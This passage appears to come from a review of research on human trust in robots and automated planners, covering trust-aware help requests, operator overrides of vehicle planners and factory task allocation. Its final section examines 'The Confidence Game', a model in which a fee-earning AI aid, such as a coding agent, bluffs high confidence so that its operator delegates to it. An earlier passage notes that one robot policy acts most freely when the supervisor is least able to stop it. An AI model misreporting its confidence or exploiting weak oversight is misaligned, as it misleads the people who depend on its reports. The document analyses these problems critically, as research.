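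The two thresholds differ because the supervisor earns 1 point for helping when the robot asks, but 0 for doing the same work in an unrequested takeover. Mangalindan and colleagues chose the zero to discourage unnecessary takeovers. If a takeover also earned 1 point, both thresholds would be 5/7.

In the experiments, the robot succeeded 97% of the time on simple objects and 75% on complex ones, where something blocked the direct path. For complex objects, an uninterrupted attempt is worth 1.25, so the robot should attempt only if $q$, the probability that the supervisor takes over, is below 0.2. For simple objects, it should attempt unless $q$ is above 0.64.

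A supervisor who knew the robot's 75% success rate and wanted a high score would never take over, since each takeover gives up 1.25 points on average. The briefing, as the paper describes it, told participants that the robot could recognise complex objects and adjust to them, but not how often it succeeded. Telling them might have prevented many takeovers and would have been a useful comparison. The robot's reason to ask also depends on takeovers earning no points. If they earned 1, an attempt at a complex object would be worth $1.25 - 0.25q$, which is never less than 1, so the robot would have no reason to ask, however little the supervisor trusted it.

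### Estimating trust from takeovers

For the first experiment, Mangalindan and colleagues recruited 39 students and excluded six for reasons such as constantly checking their phones. The other 33 each supervised 71 trials, 41 with simple objects and 30 with complex ones. The robot asked for help at random, in 10% of simple trials and 33% of complex ones, so the researchers could see how requests affected later behaviour.

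They fitted an input-output hidden Markov model to the data, in which trust is a hidden state that is either high or low. Trust affects whether the supervisor lets the robot proceed, and each trial may change it. The fitting procedure uses guessed probabilities to estimate how likely each person was to have high trust at each point. It then revises the probabilities to match those estimates, and repeats both steps until the probabilities barely change.

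Trust started high with a probability of 82%. In complex trials, supervisors let the robot proceed 94% of the time if their trust was high and 43% if it was low. In simple trials they almost always let it proceed. These are the estimated changes in trust after a complex trial:

| What happened | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| The robot succeeded | 100% | 64% |
| The robot failed or the supervisor took over | 67% | 12% |
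| The robot asked for help | 100% | 13% |

In simple trials, the robot's successes and requests for help did not change the supervisor's trust, but a failure turned high trust into low trust 71% of the time.

The fitting used no trust ratings, so "high trust" could have been a label for something else, such as patience. To check, Mangalindan and colleagues compared the estimates with ratings from 0 to 10 that participants gave after each shelf. The median estimated probability of high trust rose with the rating. They call the estimates and ratings isomorphic, which is a bit strong. Nobody gave a rating below 3, so the comparison provides little evidence about people with very low trust.

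The researchers then used the model to compute the best long-run policy. Under this policy, the robot never asks for help in simple trials. In complex trials, it asks for help until the estimated probability of high trust passes about 0.73, then attempts the task itself.

Planning ahead hardly affects this threshold. If $b$ is the probability of high trust, the supervisor lets the robot proceed with probability $0.94b + 0.43(1-b)$. A robot that cares only about the current object needs this to be above 0.8, which gives

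$$b > \frac{0.80 - 0.43}{0.94 - 0.43} \approx 0.725$$

The robot asks a distrustful supervisor for help mainly because a request earns 1 point, while an attempt she will probably interrupt earns 0.54 on average. Mangalindan and colleagues say that it asks at low trust in order to build trust, but by their own estimates an attempt turns low trust into high trust about 29% of the time, counting successes, failures and takeovers together, compared with 13% for a request. The standard error on that 13% is 17 percentage points, so requests may not repair trust at all. Requests do protect trust that is already high, since the robot cannot fail at an object it leaves alone.

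In one example, the robot initially estimates a 0.82 probability that its supervisor's trust is high. It attempts a complex object and she takes over. The takeover suggests low trust and may also reduce trust, so the estimate falls to 0.30. The robot then asks for help with about the next seven complex objects. It learns nothing about her trust from these requests, because she always helps when asked. Its estimate rises again almost entirely because the model assumes that each request has a 13% chance of restoring trust.

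If she had let the robot proceed and it had failed, the estimate would have fallen to 0.62, and the robot would have asked for help with the next three complex objects even though its chance of success on those objects would still have been 75%.

### Testing the policy

In the second experiment, 20 new participants each worked with two robots in random order, and the researchers used the data from 18 of them. Each robot faced 20 simple and 20 complex objects. One robot used the trust-aware policy. The other ignored trust and relied on the average takeover rate from the first experiment, which was 18.5% in complex trials. At that rate, an attempt was worth 1.02 points on average, compared with 1 point for asking, so this robot always attempted the task.

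The median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the other (p = 0.0007). Mangalindan and colleagues report that the trust-aware robot also had fewer takeovers and collected more objects by itself, but they give no counts. On a trust questionnaire, people gave the trust-aware robot an average of 72.1 out of 100 and the other 66.4 (p = 0.034). A check with six people whose pay depended on the score gave similar results.

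The 15-point difference is probably too large, although some improvement is more believable. By the first experiment's figures, the robot that always attempts should average about 76 points. If nobody ever took over, this robot would average about 81, and no policy can do better at these success rates. The trust-aware policy should gain at most 5 points on average. Either chance increased the difference, or the second group took over much more often than the first.

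It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from tracking trust. The experiment did not include a robot that asked for help with every complex object. Such a robot would have an expected score of about 75.5, well above the other robot's median of 69, without estimating anything about the supervisor.

### A supervisor with another job

Supervisors often have other work to do. Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, added a second task in which the supervisor had to keep a mouse cursor inside a moving ball for a total of five seconds. Doing this quickly enough earned a quarter or half a point. They used tracking performance to measure the supervisor's engagement in this task on a scale from 0 to 10.

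They also replaced the two levels of trust with a continuous scale. Eleven students rated their trust after each of 60 trials. The fitted model carries 92% of trust over to the next trial, then adjusts it based on what happened. In complex trials, it adds 0.78 after a success and 0.52 after a request for help, and subtracts 0.43 after a failure.

A request for help in a complex trial increases trust only if trust is below $0.52/0.08 = 6.5$, because trust also loses 8% in every trial. A single request would raise trust from 5 to about 5.1 but lower it from 8 to about 7.9, and repeated requests would move it towards 6.5. Mangalindan and Srivastava take the positive coefficient for requests as a sign that asking increases trust, but this interpretation doesn't account for the 8% loss.

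The chance that the supervisor lets the robot proceed with a complex object depends on her trust $T$ and her engagement $G$:

$$\Pr(\text{proceed}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.20\,T + 0.40\,G - 2.7)}}$$

A one-point increase in engagement has twice the effect of a one-point increase in trust. A supervisor absorbed in tracking the ball is likely to leave the robot alone.

Under the resulting policy, the robot never asks for help in simple trials. In complex trials, it always asks if the supervisor's engagement is below 5. Above 5, it asks only if her trust is low, and the more engaged she is, the less trust it needs to attempt the task without asking. The 20% limit on takeovers largely explains this pattern. With engagement at 5, her trust would have to be above 10 to keep takeovers below 20%. With engagement at 8, trust of 4.4 is enough, and with engagement at 10, almost any level of trust is enough.

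The robot asks for help when the supervisor is neglecting her tracking task, because her low engagement with it suggests that she is watching the robot closely and may be about to take over. After a request, the robot waits, so she can finish tracking before she helps.

Five new people tested the policy against a robot that always attempted the object, with 30 trials for each robot. The median total score was 65.75 with the policy and 57 without it. In total, people took over from the robot 16 times with the policy and 23 times without it. These results are encouraging, but the sample is very small. A robot that attempts fewer objects also gives people fewer chances to take over, so the lower count does not show that they were more willing to let it proceed.

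The second task seems to have reduced takeovers. The rate was 0.095, compared with 0.173 in *On Trust-aware Assistance-seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, the first and smaller version of the single-task study. Mangalindan and Srivastava suggest that supervisors took over less often because they had to divide their attention, which would mean that they relied on the robot more without trusting it more.

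This helped the score because the robot's chance of success was high enough. If the robot estimated its success rate at 75% but succeeded only half the time, each attempt that went ahead would lose half a point on average. Under this policy, the robot would attempt tasks most freely when the supervisor was busy or trusted it, which is when she would be least likely to stop it.

### What a request tells the supervisor

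All the complex objects in these studies were equally risky for the robot, and it decided when to ask for help based on its beliefs about the supervisor. She might reasonably assume that a request means the object is unusually difficult. If she took over earlier and the robot then asked seven times, she could underestimate its ability. A supervisor with high trust would get no requests and might conclude that every object was safe, although one in four attempts at a complex object would fail. The robot could avoid both misunderstandings by stating its chance of success each time, whether or not it asked for help.

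The model also leaves out any attempt by the supervisor to influence the robot. Suppose she thinks it succeeds with complex objects 65% of the time. If she considers only one object, she should let the robot proceed, which gives her an expected 0.55 points. But if she knows the robot's policy, she can take over once and get about seven requests in return, each worth 1 point. If the robot would otherwise have kept attempting, she gives up 0.55 points once and gains 0.45 points about seven times. If she is right about the 65%, the team benefits too. The robot, however, would treat her takeover as a temporary loss of trust, when it ought to revise its estimate of its own ability.

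A supervisor model fitted to one group of people may not suit another. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, a later study from the same research group, participants chose whether to let a hospital robot deliver medicines or steer it themselves. Trust started low with a probability of 94%, perhaps because the 16 participants were older or had seen failures in practice trials. A robot could correct a wrong estimate of initial trust after one or two takeovers, but a wrong estimate of how trust changes is harder to detect. A successful delivery turned low trust into high trust 21% of the time, compared with 64% for a success with a complex object in the shelf task.

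High trust was undesirable in the delivery study. A successful autonomous delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering the robot earned 30. The robot succeeded 75% of the time, so letting it deliver earned 12.5 points on average. It would have needed a success rate of about 87% to match steering. Yet people with high trust let it make all of their simple deliveries and 91% of their complex ones. A robot that counted this reliance as a success would encourage people to let it deliver when steering would earn more on average.

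The value of a request also depends on how well the supervisor performs. Mangalindan and colleagues give 1 point for every request, as if the supervisor never dropped anything. If she dropped one object in twenty and lost 4 points each time, a request would be worth 0.75 points on average and a takeover −0.2. The robot should then attempt a complex object unless the chance of a takeover was above about 34%, instead of 20%.

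In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) built this difference into a robot that explores tunnels. From 134 recorded missions in simulation, the robot learned to predict how much progress it would make alone and how much it would make if a person gave it a new waypoint. These predictions help it learn when a request is likely to help. It does not model trust explicitly. In tests with people, it explored more efficiently and made fewer unnecessary requests than a robot that asked whenever it had barely moved for 12 seconds or had found no new ground for 10 seconds. It also helped novices without making experts perform worse.

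The supervisor's workload also matters. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) studied a machine that labels objects on a radar screen as hostile or not and refers some of them to a person. For each object, the machine compares the expected cost of its own decision with the expected cost of hers, which rises with the number of objects she receives. For each possible workload, it selects the objects for which her decision would reduce the cost most, then picks the workload with the lowest total cost.

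Kaza and colleagues first measured how accuracy changed as the load rose from 6 to 15 objects in two minutes, using valid data from 18 people. In a second experiment with 14 valid participants, their method led to significantly lower costs than referring seven of every 30 objects at random, which is a weak baseline. In their simulations, a machine that always referred the same number of objects but chose them by risk did almost as well as the full method, so most of the benefit came from choosing the right objects.

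This robot does not need to estimate trust, because the person cannot take over an object that the robot keeps. In Mangalindan and colleagues' formula, $q$ is zero in this case. The robot then asks for help whenever its chance of success is below 5/7, and a request always means that the object is risky. However, nobody can stop the robot when it misjudges its chances.

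## Operators and an automated planner for a whole team of vehicles

In the cases so far, the operator accepts or rejects one task at a time, or takes over a single robot. When a planner assigns tasks to a whole team, changing one assignment can force changes in others. Suppose two drones must each do one of two tasks, with these values:

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Drone 2 | 9 | 2 |

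The best plan gives B to drone 1 and A to drone 2, for a total of 17. This may look like a mistake to the operator, because drone 1 is better at A than at B, and better at A than drone 2 is. If she moves drone 1 to A, drone 2 has to take B, and the total falls to 12 because drone 1 gains 2 but drone 2 loses 7.

Now suppose she knows that drone 2's heat camera has failed, so it is worth only 3 on task A. The planner's assignment is then worth 11 and her override is still worth 12, so she is right to override. The override is better whenever drone 2's true value on A is below 4. Someone who saw only the override could not tell whether it was a mistake or a correction.

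She could also tell the planner that drone 2 is worth 3 on A and let it replan. With two drones this makes no difference, but with ten she might well know about the camera without knowing how best to reassign the others.

### One operator and four vehicles

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied this division of work in experiments published between 2010 and 2015. One operator supervised four simulated vehicles: a rotary-wing drone, a fixed-wing drone, a boat and an armed drone. The vehicles searched for moving targets, tracked the ones they found and destroyed hostile ones.

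The operator decided which tasks belonged in the plan, added areas to search, and accepted or changed each new plan. She also had to approve every weapon launch. She could not assign a particular vehicle to a particular task. The planner made those assignments by auction. Each vehicle bid the value that a task would add to its own plan, and the highest bidder got the task.

This method could plan ten tasks for four vehicles in less than a second, but it did not always find the best plan. In the two-drone example, drone 1 would win task A by bidding 10 against 9, leaving drone 2 with B, for a total of 12. Clare (2013), in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, describes the algorithm as provably good but suboptimal. An operator could therefore improve on its plans even without private information.

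### How often the planner asked for attention

In the first experiment, 31 people each ran three ten-minute missions. The planner prompted them to look at a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, depending on the mission. Only nine people consistently opened the planning screen when prompted, and they changed about 30% of the plans they saw. The other 22 ignored the prompts or responded only some of the time.

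In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) report that people who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own schedule increased their workload and made the vehicles perform worse. People with video game experience tended to cooperate more with the planner, and negative attitudes towards drones were associated with poor performance. Because people chose whether to follow the prompts, some of the difference in workload and performance may come from skill or motivation.

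In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues (2011) then compared the nine cooperative operators with a perfectly obedient one, a single person who ran 27 missions, accepted every plan and never added a search area.

| Measure | The nine compared with the obedient operator |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds, no significant difference at 120 seconds |
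| Targets found | Over 20% more at every interval, and up to 50% more |
| Time that targets were tracked | No measurable improvement |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

This pattern fits how the planner worked. It planned searches only four waypoints ahead, so people could help by directing vehicles to distant areas where targets might be hiding. Tracking depends on fast, precise calculation, and the planner already tracked targets 79% to 99% of the time.

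The nine operators were busy for 44% of the mission on average, well below the 70% at which earlier research had found that performance can drop. Their workload did not differ significantly between the three intervals.

The obedient operator's vehicles covered more ground when prompts came less often. Vehicles searched when they had no other task, and tracking and attack tasks had to wait when there were fewer new plans. The interval between prompts therefore affected the allocation of work even when the operator accepted everything.

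The 50% figure overstates what a typical operator adds, because it comes from the best-performing third of the participants. Clare's later experiment, which included all 48 participants, gives a better estimate. They searched 63.0% of the area on average, compared with 56.2% for an obedient operator, an improvement of 12%. The best mission reached 85.0%, but 16 of the 96 missions did worse than the obedient operator. These figures also depend on the planner, and people would probably add less to one that could look further ahead.

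Another version let operators set the interval themselves. Maere, Clare and Cummings, in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that most people changed it. More frequent replanning led the team to destroy more targets but track them less well, so choosing an interval partly meant choosing between goals. They also report that people favoured particular intervals whatever interval they started with, but Clare and others later found, in a journal article, that the starting interval significantly influenced the intervals people chose. Both could be true if people moved towards their preferred interval but stopped short of it. In that case, the designer's choice of default would also influence which tasks get done.

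### Letting operators choose the planner's goals

An operator who keeps changing the plan may want something other than what the planner optimizes for. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (2012), Clare, Cummings and colleagues tested whether it helps to let the operator change the planner's objective, the formula it uses to score plans. Clare had already reported the experiment in a 2010 master's thesis, *Dynamic human-computer collaboration in real-time unmanned vehicle scheduling*.

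Thirty people each worked with one of three versions. The first had a fixed objective. The second let the operator choose one of five goals at a time: covering area, carrying out her own search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets or saving fuel. The third let her choose any combination of the five. Chosen goals got a weight of 1 and the others got 0.05, except for destroying hostile targets, which got 0 if she didn't choose it. Everyone ran two 20-minute missions, one with constant orders and one with new orders every five minutes.

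Overall mission performance did not differ significantly between the versions. People who could choose only one goal found the most targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when their orders were to search as much area as possible. But they had to switch goals more often, averaging 28.3 changes per mission compared with 12.4 for those who could combine goals. Three of them also destroyed a target when their orders forbade it, which nobody in the other groups did. The planner could not have destroyed a target alone, since the operator had to approve each launch.

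Operators who could combine goals understood the mission better, answering questions about it more accurately than either other group. They were also better than the fixed-objective group at reclassifying targets when new intelligence arrived. Choosing goals did not measurably increase workload, and at some points these operators replied to messages faster than those with a fixed objective.

They also gave themselves the highest ratings for performance and confidence, although their results were not measurably better. With about ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small improvement. Still, giving operators control over the planner seems to raise their confidence more reliably than it improves the team's results.

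Clare and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Forest and others with a similar outcome. Six people planned drone missions in advance and gave the highest rating to the version that gave them the most control over the objective. But the best plans, judged by the mission time and target value that the instructions emphasised, came from a version that did not let them change the objective. The participants said afterwards that they had also considered other things, such as risk, so their plans may have been better by their own standards.

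However, a list of goals does not let the operator correct the planner's facts. The operator who knows about drone 2's camera shares the planner's goal, but cannot use the weights to tell the planner that this drone is worth only 3 on task A. One participant who could combine goals wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." In game terms, this operator was looking for a best response to a planner that followed a fixed rule and did not predict people's actions.

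### Priming operators to trust more or less

In a 2013 experiment, Clare tried to change operators' trust in the planner before they started. After training, some of the 48 participants read six favourable comments from earlier users, some read six unfavourable ones, and the rest read none.

Clare had built a simulation model of the operator to predict the effect of the comments. In this model, the operator loses trust when the team does worse than expected, and then intervenes more often. Because the planner is suboptimal, more intervention improves the search, at least until the operator has too much to do. The model predicted that unfavourable comments would raise the area searched from 62.7% to 68.6% and favourable ones would lower it to 60.3%.

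Favourable comments raised trust ratings before the missions by 13.8% compared with the group that read nothing, and the difference remained about as large during the missions. Unfavourable comments did not significantly lower trust. The groups did not differ significantly on a longer questionnaire at the end of the experiment, perhaps because people had by then formed their own opinion of the planner.

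The area searched did not differ significantly between the groups. This is weak evidence against the model, because the unfavourable comments hardly changed trust and the predicted effect of the favourable ones was small. The unfavourable comments did worsen performance in other ways. Participants destroyed a target by mistake or against orders in 14 missions, 11 of them in the group that read these comments. At two points in the mission, this group also took 61% and 46% longer to answer a message than the group that read favourable comments. Clare's preferred explanation for the errors is that this group had less attention to spare and missed an order or misidentified a target.

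Clare, Cummings and Repenning (2015) report a more favourable result for frequent gamers in *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*. Gamers tended to trust the planner too much, and those primed to trust it less performed 10% better than those primed to trust it more. This fits the idea that lower trust helps people who would otherwise rely too heavily on the planner. But Clare's hypotheses before the experiment concerned all operators, so the result for gamers needs to be repeated with new participants.

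Participants in the experiment also saw a line on a graph that supposedly showed how much area earlier users had covered, which was meant to raise their expectations. The line ended at 53.2% for half the participants and at 76.6% for the others. The model predicted that the higher line would make people intervene more and improve coverage by about 8%. Neither coverage nor trust changed significantly. People who saw the higher line were 30% less confident in their own performance, and some said they were frustrated at being unable to keep up.

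These results give little support for adjusting an operator's trust through general comments about a planner. A negative review doesn't help the operator decide which plans to change. Telling her that the planner looks only four waypoints ahead would be more useful, because she could then direct vehicles to remote areas and leave the tracking to the planner.

### Robots that plan around people's responses

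The MIT planner did not predict how the operator would react to a plan. Yao, Nanko and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Resource Allocation for Human-Autonomy Teaming under Coupled Constraints*, make such a prediction part of the planning. They consider a factory where robots and people share the work, but an algorithm can control only the robots. Robot $i$ does an amount of work $x_i$ at a cost of $f_i(x_i)$, and person $k$ does an amount $y_k$ at a cost of $g_k(y_k)$. The robots solve

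$$\min_{x} \; \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_k g_k(y_k)$$
$$\text{subject to } \sum_i A_i x_i + \sum_k B_k y_k + c \le 0, \qquad y_k = q_k(x_{N_k})$$

The inequality expresses the shared limits, such as total working hours, energy and the number of products the factory must make. The matrices $A_i$ and $B_k$ convert each member's work into these quantities. The response function $q_k$ gives how much work person $k$ will do when she sees what the nearby robots $N_k$ are doing. This is a leader-follower structure in which the people's responses are known in advance.

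Suppose a robot and a person together have to make at least 12 parts. The robot makes $x$ parts at a cost of $x^2$, and the person makes $y$ parts at a cost of $2y^2$. The person makes fewer parts when the robot makes more, according to $y = 9 - x/2$.

| | Robot makes | Person makes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan if both obeyed it | 8 | 4 | 96 |
| What happens if the robot follows that plan | 8 | 5 | 114 |
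| Best plan given her response | 6 | 6 | 108 |

The robot should make only 6 parts, although it is the cheaper worker, because the person will not cut back as much as the first plan requires.

An error in the response function can be more serious than a higher cost. If she actually makes only 4 parts when the robot makes 6, the team is two parts short. Yao and colleagues prove that their method still reaches the best allocation if the response function starts out inaccurate but becomes exact after some finite time. The proof covers robots that learn a person's fixed habits, but not a person whose habits keep changing as she learns how the robots plan.

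The robots can solve the problem without a central computer. Each one receives a local version of the shared limit:

$$A_i x_i + \sum_{j \in N_i} (z_i - z_j) + c_i \le 0$$

Here $N_i$ is the set of the robot's neighbours, both robots and people, and the $c_i$ add up to $c$. The $z$ terms let neighbours trade parts of the limit. Each trade gives one neighbour what it takes from another, so the trades cancel when all the local limits are added together, and the shared limit remains. A small program uses each person's response function to trade on her behalf.

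### What the method assumes about people

The proof requires the problem to be convex. A convex function is straight or curves upwards, so a search that always moves downhill cannot get stuck in a dip above the lowest point. Yao and colleagues assume that the robots' costs and the people's response functions are smooth and convex. They also assume that the people's costs and effect on the shared limits are smooth and convex when written in terms of the robots' actions. The proof also requires that some allocation satisfies every limit with room to spare.

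Several of the operator models in earlier sections would fail this test. Heintzman and Williams's operator switches abruptly from refusing to accepting at a threshold. The curve that Mangalindan and Srivastava fitted to takeovers is smooth but S-shaped, so it curves upwards over only part of its range.

A minimum output makes the assumptions even stricter. Doing more work uses up the operator's hours but helps her meet an output target, so the two constraints have opposite signs. To keep the problem convex, the limit on hours requires a response that does not curve downwards, and the output target requires one that does not curve upwards. Only a straight line, like the response in the example above, meets both requirements. Yao and colleagues use a neural network as the response function in a simulation that includes an output target, but they do not explain how the network meets this condition.

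The simulation had five robots and two people. Yao and colleagues gave each person one of two attitudes: a risk-seeking person was happy to leave more work to the robots, while a risk-averse one preferred to do more herself. Person 1 worked more cheaply than person 2. These were the total costs:

| | Person 2 risk-seeking | Person 2 risk-averse |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 risk-seeking | 150.3 | 172.7 |
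| Person 1 risk-averse | 158.0 | 192.5 |

The robots did more when people wanted to do less. They also adjusted their work so that person 1, the lower-cost worker, would take on more. The table shows higher costs when people are cautious, partly because the costs depend only on how many parts each member makes. A risk-averse person who doubts that the robots can do the job might prevent costly failures, but the simulation does not include failures. The researchers chose the response functions and tested no real people, so the simulation illustrates the algorithm but does not establish how a factory team would behave.

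### When people also respond to one another

In the basic model, each person looks only at the robots. If people also watch each other, their choices have to be consistent, and that is where an equilibrium comes in. Suppose two people each make 9 parts, minus half of what the robot makes and half of what the other person makes:

$$y_1 = 9 - \tfrac{x}{2} - \tfrac{y_2}{2}, \qquad y_2 = 9 - \tfrac{x}{2} - \tfrac{y_1}{2}$$

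If these rules describe each person's best response, the solution is an equilibrium between the two people. Each person makes $6 - x/3$ parts when the robot makes $x$, so each makes 4 when the robot makes 6. The robot can use this formula in its problem in place of the separate response functions. Yao and colleagues say their method still applies when the equilibrium is unique and has a formula of this kind.

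The equilibrium would not be unique if each person cut back by a full part for every part the other made. If the robot made 6 parts, any split of another 6 between the two people would then be an equilibrium. The robot could predict their total output but not each person's share, which matters if one of them is more expensive. Dragan raised the same difficulty about full games between a person and a robot.

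Even with a unique equilibrium, this is not a full game between people and robots, because the people do not try to influence what the robots do next.

### Supervisors who react differently

Because people respond differently, a real team would have to estimate how its own members respond. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, recruited 51 people to supervise a simulated formation of robots searching a 50 km by 50 km region for 30 survivors. The supervisor controlled the width of the formation, so a single change affected every robot. Widening the formation made it faster but worse at detecting survivors. While supervising, participants also worked on subtraction problems and reported whenever their trust rose or fell.

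The researchers modelled trust from one moment to the next as

$$T_{k+1} = A\,T_k + B\,P_k + G$$

$T_k$ is trust, and $P_k$ measures how quickly the robots have recently found survivors compared with their longer-term record. $A$ describes how well trust persists, $B$ is the effect of performance, and $G$ is a constant. The model uses one set of numbers when performance is below the benchmark and another otherwise, so trust can fall faster than it rises.

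Williams and colleagues sorted participants into three groups:

| Group | Share of participants | Pattern of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 59.2% | Persists about equally well after good and poor performance |
| Pessimistic | 32.6% | Quick to lose, slow to gain |
| Optimistic | 8.2% | Quick to gain, slow to lose |

These percentages correspond to 29, 16 and 4 people, which adds up to 49, not 51. The optimistic group is very small, with only 4 people. The researchers chose three groups because using more produced some with only one member.

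The labels also need caution, because the sorting used only $A$. In the fitted model for the pessimistic group, $B$ is negative, so finding survivors faster than usual lowers predicted trust. That is strange for people who supposedly lose trust when the robots do badly. The performance measure may not have matched what these people were paying attention to.

The groups were still useful for prediction. Williams and colleagues fitted their models to each person's first session and tested them on the second. For the pessimistic and optimistic groups, the group model's largest error was smaller than the largest error of the individual models, which apparently fit quirks of the first session. It might therefore be better for a planner to place a new supervisor in a group than to start from nothing.

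If a planner's estimates showed that a supervisor lost trust quickly, it might search easy areas first, much as Chen and colleagues' table-clearing robot started with the bottles. This would make sense only if her loss of trust led her to make changes that did more harm than delaying the search of the hard areas. The study did not test a planner that used the trust estimates, so it does not show whether this is the case. Williams and colleagues plan to build one that guides the supervisor's trust towards an "appropriate equilibrium", meaning a steady level of trust rather than an equilibrium of a game.

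### Trust in teams with several people

With several people, the planner also has to decide whose trust to consider. *Investigating the Impact of Trust in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (Obi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared four models of trust and a baseline without trust in simulated search teams. Each team had 2, 5 or 10 people, an equal number of robots, and up to 500 seconds to deal with ten sites. The researchers ran every combination 100 times.

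One of the models, which the researchers developed themselves, raises a person's trust in a robot when the robot does better than she expected and lowers it when the robot does worse. It then averages the team's trust in each robot and gives the more trusted robots the more complex tasks.

In the smallest teams, the baseline without trust tied for the highest success rate, at 35%. In the middle-sized teams, it reached 60%, compared with 63% for the best trust model. In the largest teams, Obi and colleagues' model and one based on Guo and Yang's Beta rule tied for the highest rate, at 82%. The researchers conclude that trust matters more in larger teams and suggest there may be a threshold size.

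The evidence for this is weak. Every team had ten sites to handle, so a team of 20 had five times as many members per site as a team of 4 and should succeed more often with or without a trust model. The terrain also became harder as the teams grew, so the effect of size is hard to isolate. Obi and colleagues call their model significantly faster than the next best in the largest teams, but the average times were 48.99 and 49.14 seconds. With the reported spread and 100 runs each, a gap of more than a second could easily arise by chance.

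Averaging trust may also discard useful information, although Obi and colleagues see an advantage in keeping any one person from having too much influence. Suppose nine people rate their trust in a robot at 0.9, and the tenth, who has just watched it fail at the same task, rates it at 0.1. The average is 0.82, so the robot may well get the task. Like the operator who knows about drone 2's camera, the tenth person has information the planner lacks, so it would be better for the planner to prompt her for an explanation.

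## An aid that is paid whenever it is used

Heintzman and Williams's search aid has the same objective as its operator. A commercial aid may not, because its maker may earn a fee every time someone uses it, even when it fails. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models such an aid, which reports how confident it is about a task before the operator decides whether to do the task herself or pay the aid to do it. In the paper's example, a software engineer decides which feature requests to hand to a coding agent. The aid could mislead her even if nobody designed it to. Companies routinely tune language models on human feedback, and earlier studies cited in the paper found that this can make models manipulative.

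### What cheap talk can convey

A message is cheap talk if sending it does not directly affect anyone's payoff. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied what such messages can convey when the sender knows more than the receiver and the two want somewhat different things. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only a range that contains the truth, and the messages can be more informative when the two have closer preferences.

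Wolitzky (2024) works through a simple version in *Lecture 4*, from a course at MIT. The truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants to pick that number, and the sender wants her to pick one that is higher by a fixed amount, the sender's bias. If the bias is 0.1, the most the sender can credibly say is whether the truth lies below or above 0.3. The receiver then picks the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. A sender that sees exactly 0.3 would like her to pick 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either message. If the bias is 0.25 or more, the messages convey nothing.

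An aid that always wants the operator to say yes would send whichever report made her more likely to delegate, so its reports would carry no information. Wolitzky lists this case among the games in which no equilibrium is informative. In the Confidence Game, reports can still carry some information because some aids are honest and the others may want to keep the operator's trust for later tasks.

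### The game and a worked example

An aid in this game has two fixed traits, and the operator can see neither. It is either honest or strategic. An honest aid always reports its true confidence, while a strategic one reports whatever will earn it the most in fees. It also has high or low ability, which determines how many tasks it finds easy. Each round has four steps:

1. The aid learns privately whether the task is easy or hard for it.
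2. It reports high or low confidence.
3. The operator pays the fee and delegates the task, or does it herself.
4. If she delegated, she sees whether the aid succeeded. Otherwise, she learns nothing about how it would have done.

The operator has to judge the aid's honesty and ability from the same few events, and one event can be evidence for one but against the other. For example, a low report can make the aid look more honest but less able.

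Suppose a finished task is worth 10 to the operator. She always succeeds when she does it herself, but the effort reduces her payoff to 6. The aid's fee is 1, so delegating a task with a chance of success $p$ is worth $10p - 1$, which is more than 6 if $p$ is above 0.7. If the aid succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, she would like to delegate all the easy tasks and none of the hard ones.

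She sees only the report, so she has to ask how likely it is that a high report comes from an easy task. The odds she needs are

$$\frac{0.7 - 0.4}{0.9 - 0.7} = 1.5$$

or three easy tasks for every two hard ones. If strategic aids report high confidence on everything, the odds she gets are

$$\frac{\theta}{(1-h)(1-\theta)}$$

where $\theta$ is the share of tasks that are easy and $h$ is the chance that the aid is honest. Suppose 60% of tasks are easy and half of all aids are honest. Out of 100 tasks, the 60 easy ones all get high reports, and so do the 20 hard ones that go to strategic aids. The odds are 3, the expected chance of success is 77.5%, and she delegates. With no honest aids, the odds fall to 1.5 and she is indifferent.

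| Honest aids | High reports per 100 tasks | Success rate after a high report | Operator's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60 | 90% | 7.2 |
| Half | 80 | 77.5% | 6.6 |
| None | 100 | 70% | 6.0 |

An honest aid would add 1.2 per task to the 6 the operator can get alone. When half the aids are strategic, she loses half of this gain, even though she knows exactly how strategic aids behave.

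### Why honest reporting breaks down

Arghal and colleagues solve the game for two rounds. In the second, a strategic aid has no later fees to lose, so it reports high confidence on hard tasks too.

Honest reporting is not an equilibrium in the first round. Suppose the operator believes that even strategic aids report honestly. She then takes every high report to mean an easy task, and if the aid fails, she assumes this was one of the 10% of easy tasks that go wrong. A strategic aid could bluff on a hard task and fail without losing any of her trust. If it honestly reported low, it would lose the fee and look less able. Strategic aids would therefore bluff, and her belief would be false.

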